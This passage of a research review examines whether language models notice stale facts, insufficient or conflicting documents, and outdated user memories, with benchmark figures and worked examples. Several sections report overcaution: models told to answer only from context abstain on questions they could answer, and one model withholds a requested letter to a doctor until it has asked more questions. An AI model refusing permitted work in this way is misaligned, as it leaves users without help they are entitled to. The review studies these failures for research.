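A small drop in accuracy from direct to indirect probes can mean that the model did poorly on the direct ones. At low effort with its own search, Qwen3.7-Max did better on indirect probes about deaths than on direct ones, but only because it got 21% of the direct ones right.

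### Why the models missed the changes

The shared set-up recorded every search query, so Phukan and colleagues could see where the failures came from. For 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, in at least 75% of the failures on deaths, the model either didn't search or ran only searches that couldn't have revealed the death. On ended terms, in a median of 50% of failures, the model never explicitly checked whether the person still held the post.

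Claude Opus 4.7's main problem on the requests about deaths was failing to search. It made no search on 68% of them at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it made at least two searches, it got 79% right at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the median of 82% for the other models. GPT-5.4 also often failed to search at low effort, making no search on 58.5% of a common set of requests about deaths. At high effort it searched on 97.5% of them, with a median of 16 queries, and had the best score of any model on deaths. The test does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

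In the shared set-up, the researchers told every model the current date and a training cutoff (January 2026 if the developer doesn't report one), and instructed it to search if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. The instruction could work only if the model noticed that its answer relied on such a fact. But someone who suggests a person to write a foreword doesn't normally think to check whether that person is still alive.

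A model can even search for a person's work and not find out that the person has died. When asked for veteran British artists who could create a new digital landscape, Qwen3.7-Max ran four searches at high effort, including one for David Hockney's iPad landscapes. It then recommended Hockney, who had died on 11 June, as the obvious choice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, looking for a veteran German filmmaker, checked whether Edgar Reitz was alive but not whether Alexander Kluge was, and recommended Kluge, who had died in March.

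More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to check. Among the seven models tested with shared search at both levels of reasoning effort, high effort reduced how often models failed on deaths without running a relevant search by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points.

Models miss deaths more often than they miss the end of a term of office. Phukan and colleagues suggest this is because office-holders change routinely, so a model is more inclined to check whether someone still holds a post than whether they are alive. In their search records, models did search more readily when a term had ended, but the reason is a conjecture.

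The wording of the requests could also matter. Each request about office-holders had to require someone with the powers of the post, and some published examples specify "current" heads of government. The shared instructions told the models how to interpret that word and to search for time-sensitive facts. The published requests about deaths often use words like "veteran" or "legendary", which suggest no need to check whether the person is alive. Adding "living" to these requests would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

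Deaths are also not especially unlikely among the people in these examples. Kluge was born in 1932 and Hockney in 1937. Roughly 14% of people aged 90 die within a year, while an office that people hold for five years on average changes hands in about 18% of years. A model that combined a person's birth year with today's date would have good reason to check whether the person was still alive.

### When is a check worth its price?

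One remedy is to tell the model to verify every fact behind its answer. Phukan and colleagues expect this to help but point out that the checks multiply. To recommend five speakers, a model might have to check that each is alive, still active and still in the same job, which makes 15 checks. If one speaker fails a check, the replacement needs three more. Kale gives a price of $10 per 1,000 searches for OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools, so 15 searches would cost 15 cents, but the user also has to wait.

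A better rule would search only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) defines the value of a search in this way, as the expected improvement over answering immediately, and then subtracts the cost of getting the information. For a single assumption, the calculation could be

net value = p × f × H − (1 − p) × b × H − c

where p is the chance that the assumption is now false, f the chance that a search reveals this, H the harm of a wrong answer, b the chance that a search spoils a right one, and c the price of the search, including the user's time. The table uses invented figures, with f at 90%, c at 5 cents and, for now, b at zero.

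| Assumption | Chance it is now false | Harm if wrong | Expected benefit of a search | Worth 5 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 92-year-old author is alive | 8% | $20 | $1.44 | Yes |
| A 40-year-old author is alive | 0.1% | $20 | $0.02 | No |
| A museum is open next month | 2% | $50 | $0.90 | Yes |
| City A's permit rule is unchanged | 0.5% | $1,000 | $4.50 | Yes |

The permit rule has the second-lowest chance of change but the strongest case for a search, because the woman in City A could face a large fine. Phukan and colleagues likewise argue that the decision to search should depend on more than the chance of change, since death is unlikely for most people but would invalidate any recommendation that depends on the person being available.

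The answer changes if searching can introduce errors. For the permit rule, a search is no longer worthwhile once its chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one exceeds about 0.45%. Raising the fine barely changes that limit, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether it comes from outdated weights or a bad search result. For facts that rarely change, the quality of a search can therefore matter much more than its price.

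A model would also have to estimate these quantities for each question. The chance that an answer has changed is hard to estimate. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) found that models handle stable questions reasonably well but do worse as answers need to be more recent. The harm of a mistake depends on what the user plans to do with the answer, which the model may not know.

Even a perfect calculation covers only the assumptions a model thinks of. Phukan and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where to go on safari next month, when a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. The model confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it. If it had known about the drought, it could easily have worked out that there would be fewer animals to see. But to check for a drought, it would first have had to think of that possibility among all the things that could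 spoil a safari.

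## Does a model notice when its documents are missing, old or in conflict?

After a search returns a text, the model still has to judge whether it supplies the missing information. In the permit example, only the current rental bylaw does. A page about parking permits is irrelevant. Last year's rental bylaw seems to help because it gives a clear, official answer, but that answer is now wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rises when a relevant article is in the context. But a well-calibrated model would become confident only when given the current bylaw, and would stay unsure when given either of the other two documents.

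### Enough to answer, but possibly wrong

A document can be relevant to a question without answering it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining what the error means is relevant but useless. A passage that names CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is enough to answer. (Robert Cailliau, who helped to develop the web at CERN, has called the story a myth, so a passage can be enough to answer and still be false.)

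*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this distinction. A context is sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. Documents that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

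Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can check for sufficiency while a user waits. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 question-document pairs. But the definition deliberately allows a sufficient document to be wrong, so last year's bylaw would pass the check.

A system that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers. The models Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents, partly because they already knew the answer or could supply a missing step. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong. On one set of questions, this raised the accuracy of a Gemma model's answers by more than 10% when the system answered only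 the questions it was surest about. On another set, where Gemma did poorly overall, the label did not help.

### Do documents make a model more cautious or less?

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These figures combine questions that the documents answered with questions they didn't, so part of the fall is the intended effect of giving models the information they need to answer. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without documents is also odd, because a model that declines every question isn't distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

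More worryingly, Gemma answered 66.1% of questions wrongly when given insufficient documents, compared with 10.2% when given none, according to Rashtchian and Juan. The questions with insufficient documents may have been harder, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A larger test on newer models had the opposite result. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used a 31 March 2025 copy of the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*. They wrote 700 questions that this copy could answer and 300 about things added to the wiki later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour gives. They counted an abstention as correct only if the model stated that it lacked the information. Answering that copper horse armour doesn't exist counted as a failure, because neither the old wiki nor the model's training could establish that.

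The table shows averages over 27 models, 13 of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Documents | Correct abstention on the 300 later questions | Accuracy on the 700 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages, retrieved once | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of retrieval | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made the models much more likely to abstain when they lacked the answer. The two studies' results differ partly because the documents answered none of the 300 later questions, so the change didn't come from documents supplying answers. The passages may also have made missing information easier to detect. For example, Gemma 4 31B wrote that its text listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper. The result also held when the researchers counted denials as abstentions.

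Further retrieval added almost no accuracy and undid part of the gain in correct abstention. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that access to search makes models abstain less on unanswerable questions. When asked about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one round of retrieval, but after more retrieval it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the extra passages or the repeated decision to continue caused the decline, but retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered correct abstention.

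Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. Some recent models, including the Qwen3.5 family, often denied that the new item existed, much as ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro. Without documents, step-by-step reasoning made such denials more common, and correct abstention fell significantly in 8 of the 13 models that could run with or without that reasoning.

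### What "answer only from these documents" costs

A developer can tell a model not to fill gaps from memory. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this instruction with three-part questions whose documents covered only some of the parts. For one question, the text included the fact that a visa applicant had paid the UK health surcharge but not what the payment bought, a gap that a model might fill from memory by adding that healthcare was then free.

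With no instruction about how to use the documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the documents didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. With a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the documents and say which parts they didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

The remaining errors were subtler. The models turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a score of 6.5 for everyone, and "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". Even with the instruction, a second, stricter judge model found such additions in 17% to 19% of the covered parts. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the effect of the instruction is too large to result from quirks in the scoring.

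The same kind of instruction can stop a model from answering questions it could otherwise answer when retrieval fails. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from its context received true but off-topic passages. It abstained on all 147 questions, although it answered 83.7% correctly without documents and without that instruction. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without documents and replied "Not enough information" with them. *MuninAI* (2026), which tested research assistants built on several models, reports a similar effect. Adding a fixed set of retrieved abstracts raised abstentions from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8, and both models did worse than they did without documents.

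Ignoring memory is the safer policy for the permit question, because the law may have changed, but it discards a good answer about Kaepernick's past teams. A model could instead report that the documents don't cover the question, then give the answer from its training data with a date. To do this, it would have to keep track of where each part of its answer came from, which seems difficult given the strengthened claims in Mohammadi's test.

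### Search results that the model doesn't open

In the tests so far, the document was either missing or didn't cover the point. A model can also give an outdated answer when the right one is available to it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested. The facts covered company officers, company finances, athletes' clubs, deaths, drug labels and chemical classifications.

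In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal and told that the date was 8 August 2026. Luna ran one search restricted to PayPal's website. It received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

With its own search system, Luna answered from the *snippets*, the short extracts in a list of results, in 53.6% of runs. It was still right on 93.5% of plain questions, so the PayPal answer is an exception.

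The researchers then gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same fixed list of ten results for each fact. One result in each list contained the current answer, and the models could open the pages.

| How the model used the pages | Stale answers | Citations that contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened none | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 6.4% |
| Opened at least one but cited none of those | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.6% |
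| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% (8 of 632) | 2.3% |

The models chose when to open pages, so these figures don't show that opening pages prevents stale answers. Qwen3-8b opened no page in 76.0% of its runs and was also the least accurate model, so model strength may explain part of the difference. The type of fact also matters. Among the open models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about athletes' clubs were stale. For 70% of the facts about clubs, at least one snippet named the old club, and for 72% at least one named the new club, so the snippets often conflicted.

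With the fixed list, Luna skipped the pages in only 9.9% of runs, but its accuracy on plain questions was 91.8%, slightly lower than with its own search. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the two search systems returned different results.

A further experiment is more conclusive because the researchers controlled what each model saw. They showed the models 50 claims that athletes still played for their former clubs and counted how often the models agreed.

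| What the model had | Gemma-4-31b | Gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma failed 14 times, each time without opening a page, and all 14 failures disappeared when the page was in the prompt. Qwen agreed with eight false claims when it had the correct page but only one when it had no documents, perhaps because it then rejected or declined to judge nearly everything. Providing the page is therefore enough for some models but not for others.

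When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers pointed to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A program that compared each answer with its cited page could therefore flag most of the stale answers. It would miss the PayPal answer, because the article Luna cited was equally outdated.

### How the old answer survives inside the model

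Walters and colleagues looked at a model's internal processing to find out why it might keep an old answer after receiving the right page. A language model passes text through a stack of layers before it chooses the next word. The *logit lens* converts the activity at an intermediate layer into a score for each possible next word, as if the model had to answer at that point.

Each test prompt included a false statement that an athlete still played for a former club. A second version added the athlete's current Wikipedia page. The researchers measured how much the page changed each club's score, averaged over the upper third of the layers. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, at one layer of Qwen3-8b, the page raised the score of Barcelona, his new club, by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle United's by 5.96. Barcelona gained 21.55 on Newcastle, and the model answered correctly.

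The table gives the average changes, which are comparable only within a model.

| Model | New club, when the model updated | Old club, when the model updated | New club, when it failed | Old club, when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31b | +19.0 | −21.2 | +5.7 | −0.5 |
| Gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8b | +9.5 | −7.4 | +3.4 | −2.4 |

Even in the failures, the page increased support for the new club. In Gemma, it barely reduced support for the old one, so the old club stayed ahead. In Qwen's failures, the new club typically led early in the upper layers but fell behind in the last few.

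Walters and colleagues emphasise that the old answer was not suppressed enough. That describes Gemma well, though Gemma failed only nine times. In the other two models, the logit lens shows that support for the new answer and suppression of the old one both shrank to between 33% and 39% of their usual size, so the page had less influence overall. A second method of reading the layers, however, shows a larger loss of suppression than of support in all three models. Nobody has yet intervened on these signals to test whether weak suppression causes the failures. The prompt also stated the old club outright, so the page had to outweigh both that sentence and the model's memory.

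### When memory and a document disagree

Earlier studies of such conflicts produced opposite results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to keep their remembered answer when researchers swapped a name in the text (as reported in Setiawan, 2026, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*). In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues attributed this to the crude edits and found that models readily accepted contradicting text when it was coherent and convincing.

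Setiawan tested whether three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, would abstain when a convincing document was wrong. In a passage about the singer of a song, for instance, he replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and left the rest intact. He told the models to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage contained a false answer. Of the answers they gave after seeing a false one, 63% repeated the false name.

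The models had followed their instruction, since the false passage contained enough information to answer the question. Asking them to reason first about whether the passage was sufficient reduced the rate only to 37.8%. But the models could answer only 12% of these questions from memory, so this mostly tested how they handle false documents when they have no strong competing knowledge.

Setiawan also tried a rule that compares the document's answer with the one the model gives from memory, and abstains if the model is confident and the two disagree. This cut answers based on false passages to 13.3%. With correct passages, however, it abstained on 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly without the rule. The rule would be especially unhelpful after a change in the law because, although the new bylaw is right, a model that confidently remembers "registration" would abstain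 on reading it.

Whether to trust the document depends on how reliable each source is for that particular fact. Let m be the chance that the remembered answer is right and d the chance that the document is. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers never match, then once they disagree

P(document right) = d(1 − m) / (1 − dm)

P(memory right) = m(1 − d) / (1 − dm)

The document is the better choice whenever d is greater than m. The values in the table are invented, except for 67%, which is the chance calculated earlier for an office-holder 18 months after the cutoff.

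| Disagreement | m | d | Document right | Memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-holder, against today's official page | 67% | 95% | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Office-holder, against an undated page | 67% | 60% | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| State capital, against a forum post | 99.9% | 90% | 1% | 99% | 0.1% |

A model that always trusted documents would get the state capital wrong, and one that always trusted its memory would get the office-holder wrong. In the second row, neither answer is good enough to give without a warning, so the model should look for a dated source. For this calculation, the model needs to know the document's date and origin. It also needs to know how likely the remembered fact is to have changed, which confidence signals don't show.

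Agreement between a model and its documents can also mislead. A model trained before the law changed will give the same answer as last year's bylaw, "registration", because both contain the same old information. Setiawan found a related weakness in a program that checked for contradictions between the passages and the model's remembered answer. The program accepted a wrong answer when both gave it.

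On the open web, accurate documents also appear alongside false ones. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation both before and after it published articles on those claims, so publishing a correction doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it. When an error persists after publication, the model may not have searched, may not have found the article or may have given more weight to other pages, and each problem would need a different remedy.

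### Does confidence move by the right amount?

New evidence often doesn't settle a question, so a model should sometimes change its confidence without changing its answer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduces EvolveCast, a test of whether models do this. It matches 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, with 1,613 news items.

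A model gives its confidence twice, first with only the question and then with a news item and a later date. The researchers compare the change in its confidence with the change in Metaculus users' combined forecast over the same period. If a credible rumour moved the users' forecast from 55% to 70%, for example, the model's confidence should move by a similar amount. The researchers don't score models against the final outcome, because a forecast of 100% based on thin evidence may turn out to be right by luck.

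The six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, did poorly. When the researchers classified each change as up, down or no real change, the best model matched the human forecasters on only 35% of the items. Every model's forecast was, on average, further from the human forecast after reading the news than before. Giving the models all the earlier news instead of only the latest item lowered agreement for the two larger reasoning models, and showing the models an earlier human forecast didn't help.

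The models did better when asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. The best one then agreed with the human forecasters on nearly 49% of items, compared with 34% when the researchers calculated the direction from its two confidence scores, so its scores did not reflect everything it could extract from the news.

Yuan and colleagues describe the changes as too conservative and suggest that the large amount of training data anchors the models to their first forecast. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the scoring makes the size of the changes hard to judge. The models stated their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, which can't express small changes. The researchers also transformed the human forecasts with a formula that turns a probability P into

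h = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(2P)))

This turns a rise from 55% to 70% into a rise from 53.4% to 61.9%. If they left the models' scores untransformed, as their description suggests, a model that exactly matched the 15-point human change would appear to have changed almost twice as much as people did.

The forecasts are also only loosely matched to the news, since forecasters may have reacted to other articles or to an approaching deadline. EvolveCast is therefore reasonable evidence that small models update inconsistently, but weaker evidence that they update too little, and it doesn't cover frontier models.

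### Collections that change

Many systems search a private collection, such as a company's handbook or a council's bylaws, instead of the open web. What the collection lacks can change whenever someone adds, edits or deletes a file, even if nothing changes in the outside world. The *Minecraft* test covers a collection that nobody has updated. The other problems in this table follow from how retrieval works, but the suggested remedies are conjecture.

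| Situation | Possible mistake | What the model could be told |
|---|---|---|
| The collection is behind the world | Denying that a new rule exists | When the collection was last updated, and today's date |
| Someone has edited a document | Answering from an earlier copy | The date of each version and which one is in force |
| Someone has deleted a document | Repeating text that is still in the conversation, or concluding that no rule exists | That the document was withdrawn, and why |
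| The search misses a document | Reporting that the collection has no answer | That the results are only a selection |

When a document has been deleted, a model can't tell from its absence alone whether the content still applies. If a council removed last year's bylaw because a new one had replaced it, the old text is now misleading. If it removed the file while reorganising its website, the rule may still apply.

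A failed search would be better evidence if the model had a list of what the collection is supposed to contain. If the council's collection holds every bylaw in force and was complete this morning, a thorough search that finds no licence requirement is good evidence that there isn't one. The same result would be almost no evidence about renting out a flat if the collection covered only parking and planning. A search can also miss documents that are in the collection. For 9% of the answerable *Minecraft* questions, the five retrieved passages did not include the passage behind the question.

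Thakur and colleagues did not tell their models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge, and they haven't tested whether telling them would reduce the denials. This would be easy to try, but the test would also need questions about items that have never existed, because the models might start accepting any armour a player made up.

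## Does a model notice when what it knows about the user is missing or out of date?

A model can learn that a user has moved house, changed jobs or started taking a new medicine only from the user or from records the user lets it see, such as earlier conversations, a calendar or a shopping account. Nobody publishes these changes, so the model can't find them by searching, as it can when a council publishes a changed bylaw.

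Suppose Maya, a freelance designer, tells an assistant in March that she lives in Ireland and asks about pensions. In June, she moves to Portugal. In September, she starts a new conversation and asks how much of her income to set aside for tax, without mentioning the move.

If the assistant keeps nothing from earlier conversations, it lacks the detail it needs, but it could at least notice this because no country appears in its context. If it can reread the March conversation, it has a detail that was true then and has since changed. The date of that conversation is a reason for doubt, and later messages may contain clues, such as a question in July about electricity suppliers in Lisbon. But a memory system may have reduced the March conversation to the note "lives in Ireland". If the note has no date, the model can't tell whether the system saved it yesterday or five years ago.

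As in the permit example, a web search would return accurate rules for the wrong place. Deleting the old note wouldn't be right either, because Maya may still need the Irish rules for last year's tax return.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, found that search helps little when a question leaves something out. They collected 653 questions about images from Korean online communities and rewrote each one to make it explicit. Rewriting alone raised models' scores by 8 to 22 percentage points. Models still scored lower on the original questions with web search than on the rewritten ones without it.

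### Asking or assuming

A model may recognise that a question is missing a detail and still not ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. For example, the start date of *MasterChef Junior* in 2018 depends on whether the user means the US or the UK. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When told to answer the same questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5%. They asked even less often when given Wikipedia passages.

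The gap between recognising and asking is probably smaller than it looks from those numbers. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was just a habit of using that label. The instruction to answer discouraged questions. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1. A model can also deal with the *MasterChef* question by giving both dates, but it can't give Maya the tax rules of every country.

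*Tell Me More!* (2024) introduced a set of vague tasks with the missing details marked, and a model trained to ask for those details. But newer systems still tend to assume the missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines deep research agents, which run many searches and write a report. When these agents acknowledged that a request was incomplete, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

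Stating the assumption did not reliably improve the reports. In three of the four test conditions, incomplete requests reduced answer quality more when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing the omission. Perhaps agents mainly notice the omissions that matter most, in which case those reports would be worse anyway. A score for the finished report also doesn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that Maya can correct "assuming you still live in Ireland" as soon as she reads it.

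### Details an agent could look up

Sometimes the missing detail is on the user's phone or in an account the agent can open. Phukan and colleagues showed in a test that models often fail to check for changes nobody mentions. They cite three earlier benchmarks as evidence that agents rarely look for missing information, but at least two of those papers support only a weaker claim.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks on simulated Apple devices. In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone's sound balance is set far to one side, so the agent has to check the accessibility settings, centre the balance and switch on mono audio. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks.

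The researchers then studied 156 partly successful attempts in which the agent could have discovered what it needed. Agents repeatedly explored too little, left features half configured, or changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. The pass rate doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything.

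*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping and travel planning. Shoppers often leave out their clothing size or delivery address, and the agent has to look it up with a tool. GPT-5.2 did best, with 54.2% of its shopping carts and 35.0% of its travel plans entirely correct. Many failures had nothing to do with missing details. In 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the most common problem was failing to combine the parts into a plan that worked as a whole, for example one that stayed within a budget. GPT-5.2 looked things up often, making about 224 tool calls per travel task. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that even the best agents "may omit necessary tool calls" in long tasks.

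A detail that an agent looks up can also be out of date. If Maya has not updated her shopping account, an agent that fetches her address from it will send her order to Ireland.

### Memories that have gone out of date

LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of whether assistants remember what users told them in previous conversations. It includes facts that change, but according to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), the updates span at most two conversations. Later tests cover these changes more closely.

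*MemTrace* (2026) follows 835 facts about 20 users and asks about each fact repeatedly. Models that reread the whole history answered questions about recent facts well but did worse as the facts got older. Some separate memory systems declined almost every question about a fact the user had never mentioned, but they rarely gave a correct answer when the question contained a false assumption.

*MemLens* (2026), which includes images in the conversations, gives examples of both kinds of gap. One model was asked for the user's current favourite dip and answered hummus, although the user had switched to spinach artichoke dip. Another model said that the words "rice is life" were black, even though the researchers had removed the image that showed them.

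In these examples, a model only needs to find the latest statement or notice that there isn't one. But people often reveal a change without announcing it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, so the model can't safely rely on the old information about commuting for now. The researchers placed the earlier and later remarks among unrelated conversations, with up to 150,000 tokens in total.

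For each scenario, they then asked directly whether the old detail still held, made a request that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on it. For Maya, these might be "Do I still live in Ireland?", "Since I live in Ireland, which tax forms do I need?" and "How much should I set aside for tax?" The table gives the share of correct responses, first for changes to the detail itself and then for knock-on effects.

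| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old detail | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of any existing system, 55.2%. It nearly always recognised a direct change when asked, but it usually went along with a user who assumed the old situation still held.

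Some of these failures are more serious than others. In one request that assumes the old detail, the user asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, which would still be useful once a broken leg heals. Some clues are also weak. In one scenario, the model is supposed to conclude that a user has left Portland because they found a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The user could have been on holiday, so asking might be the best response. These objections don't explain the poor results on clear moves, such as the one from Seattle.

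The researchers also examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. For the first two kinds of request, it retrieved the new information in 77.5% of cases. Even with the new information retrieved, it failed 99% of the requests that assumed the old detail. The problem started when the new information arrived, because LightMem often found the related old memory but classified only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update. It kept both versions, so the model had to choose between them.

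CUPMEM, a memory system, makes that choice when it saves new information. It checks which older memories the new information affects and marks them as current, outdated or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the improvement was smallest on ordinary requests like Maya's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system did better on those than GPT-4o-mini did with CUPMEM. The same researchers designed CUPMEM and the test, so an independent test would be useful.

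A system that updates its memories can also discard too much. Maya's move changes her address but not her profession. *PACMI* (2026) introduces a 100-case test for this error. Each case contains a chain of memories that new evidence undermines and a related memory that remains valid. The questions cover the past as well as the present, so a system that deleted "lives in Ireland" would fail a question about last year's tax return.

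*STALE* covers only changes that leave a clue in the conversation. If Maya never mentions Lisbon, the assistant's only reason to check whether she has moved is the age of the old note.

### Knowing something about the user can hide the rest

Even accurate memories may make a model less likely to mention what it doesn't know about the user. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) gave five models 30 requests for advice from 10 invented people, with and without stored information about each person. Another model counted the relevant missing details that each response mentioned. With memory, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned 2.18 on average, down from 2.55, and Llama 3.3 70B mentioned 1.09, down from 1.76. The other three models also mentioned fewer.

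Some decline in questions is natural, because a model that already has a detail doesn't need to ask for it. The increase in invented information is harder to excuse. At most 1% of responses contained it without memory, compared with 3.7% to 11.7% with memory, depending on the model. Litvak and Liu suggest that having a few personal facts encourages a model to fill in the others. But harmful advice was also less common with memory in all five models.

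Their remedy is to give the model a list of the kinds of information it may lack, covering the user's health, deadlines, finances, history, roles and feelings. The system fills in each item or marks it "unknown". With this list added to the stored information, the models mentioned between 2.89 and 4.24 missing details, and invented information fell to between 1.7% and 4.0%. Usefulness ratings fell slightly, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for most models.

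Whether the extra caution is welcome depends on the request. In one example, a 67-year-old man in remission from prostate cancer asks for a letter telling his doctor that he has decided to stop getting recommended vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the letter when it had only the memory, but when it also had the list, it withheld the letter and first asked about his oncologist. That question could prevent serious harm, but he might find it patronising if he had already discussed the decision with his oncologist.

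The list also wouldn't show that Maya had moved. Her country would be listed as "Ireland", so the system would not mark it as unknown. The list would need to record when she supplied each detail as well.

### When time passes within a conversation

Maya could also return to the March conversation instead of starting a new one. Her September message would then come straight after the last one from March in the model's input, with nothing to mark the gap unless the system adds dates. Information from tools can go out of date too. An agent has to look up a share price again after an hour, but it only needs to look up the radius of the Earth once.

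Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models can judge when to look again. They wrote conversations for 76 situations, from stock trading to archive research, and varied the time before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether each agent should answer from what it had or use a tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed. Their score is

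score = ½ × (share of "use a tool" cases where the model used one + share of "answer directly" cases where it did not)

so a model that always used a tool would get 50%, as would one that never did. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, even though these were the cases that people found clear.

With timestamps, most models used tools more often in both kinds of case, so the dates seem to have made them more cautious without much improving their judgment. They also used tools more in longer conversations, perhaps because they treated the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed. Qwen3 models rarely considered the time, and timestamps appeared in less than 4% of their written reasoning. A general reminder that time might have passed had little effect, but detailed rules with examples helped some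 reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3.

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model can notice the date and still ignore it. In one of their Chinese-language scenarios, a user has a medical check-up on 6 May and notes about fasting beforehand. On 5 June, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. Nothing in the conversation shows whether the user went to the appointment.

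Four of the five models usually checked the date with a clock tool. After the appointment had passed, 42 of 92 replies that followed a clock check still treated it as upcoming. Across three versions of the test, these four models gave outdated advice in 120 of 346 replies, and in 116 of those 120 their written reasoning stated that the date had passed.

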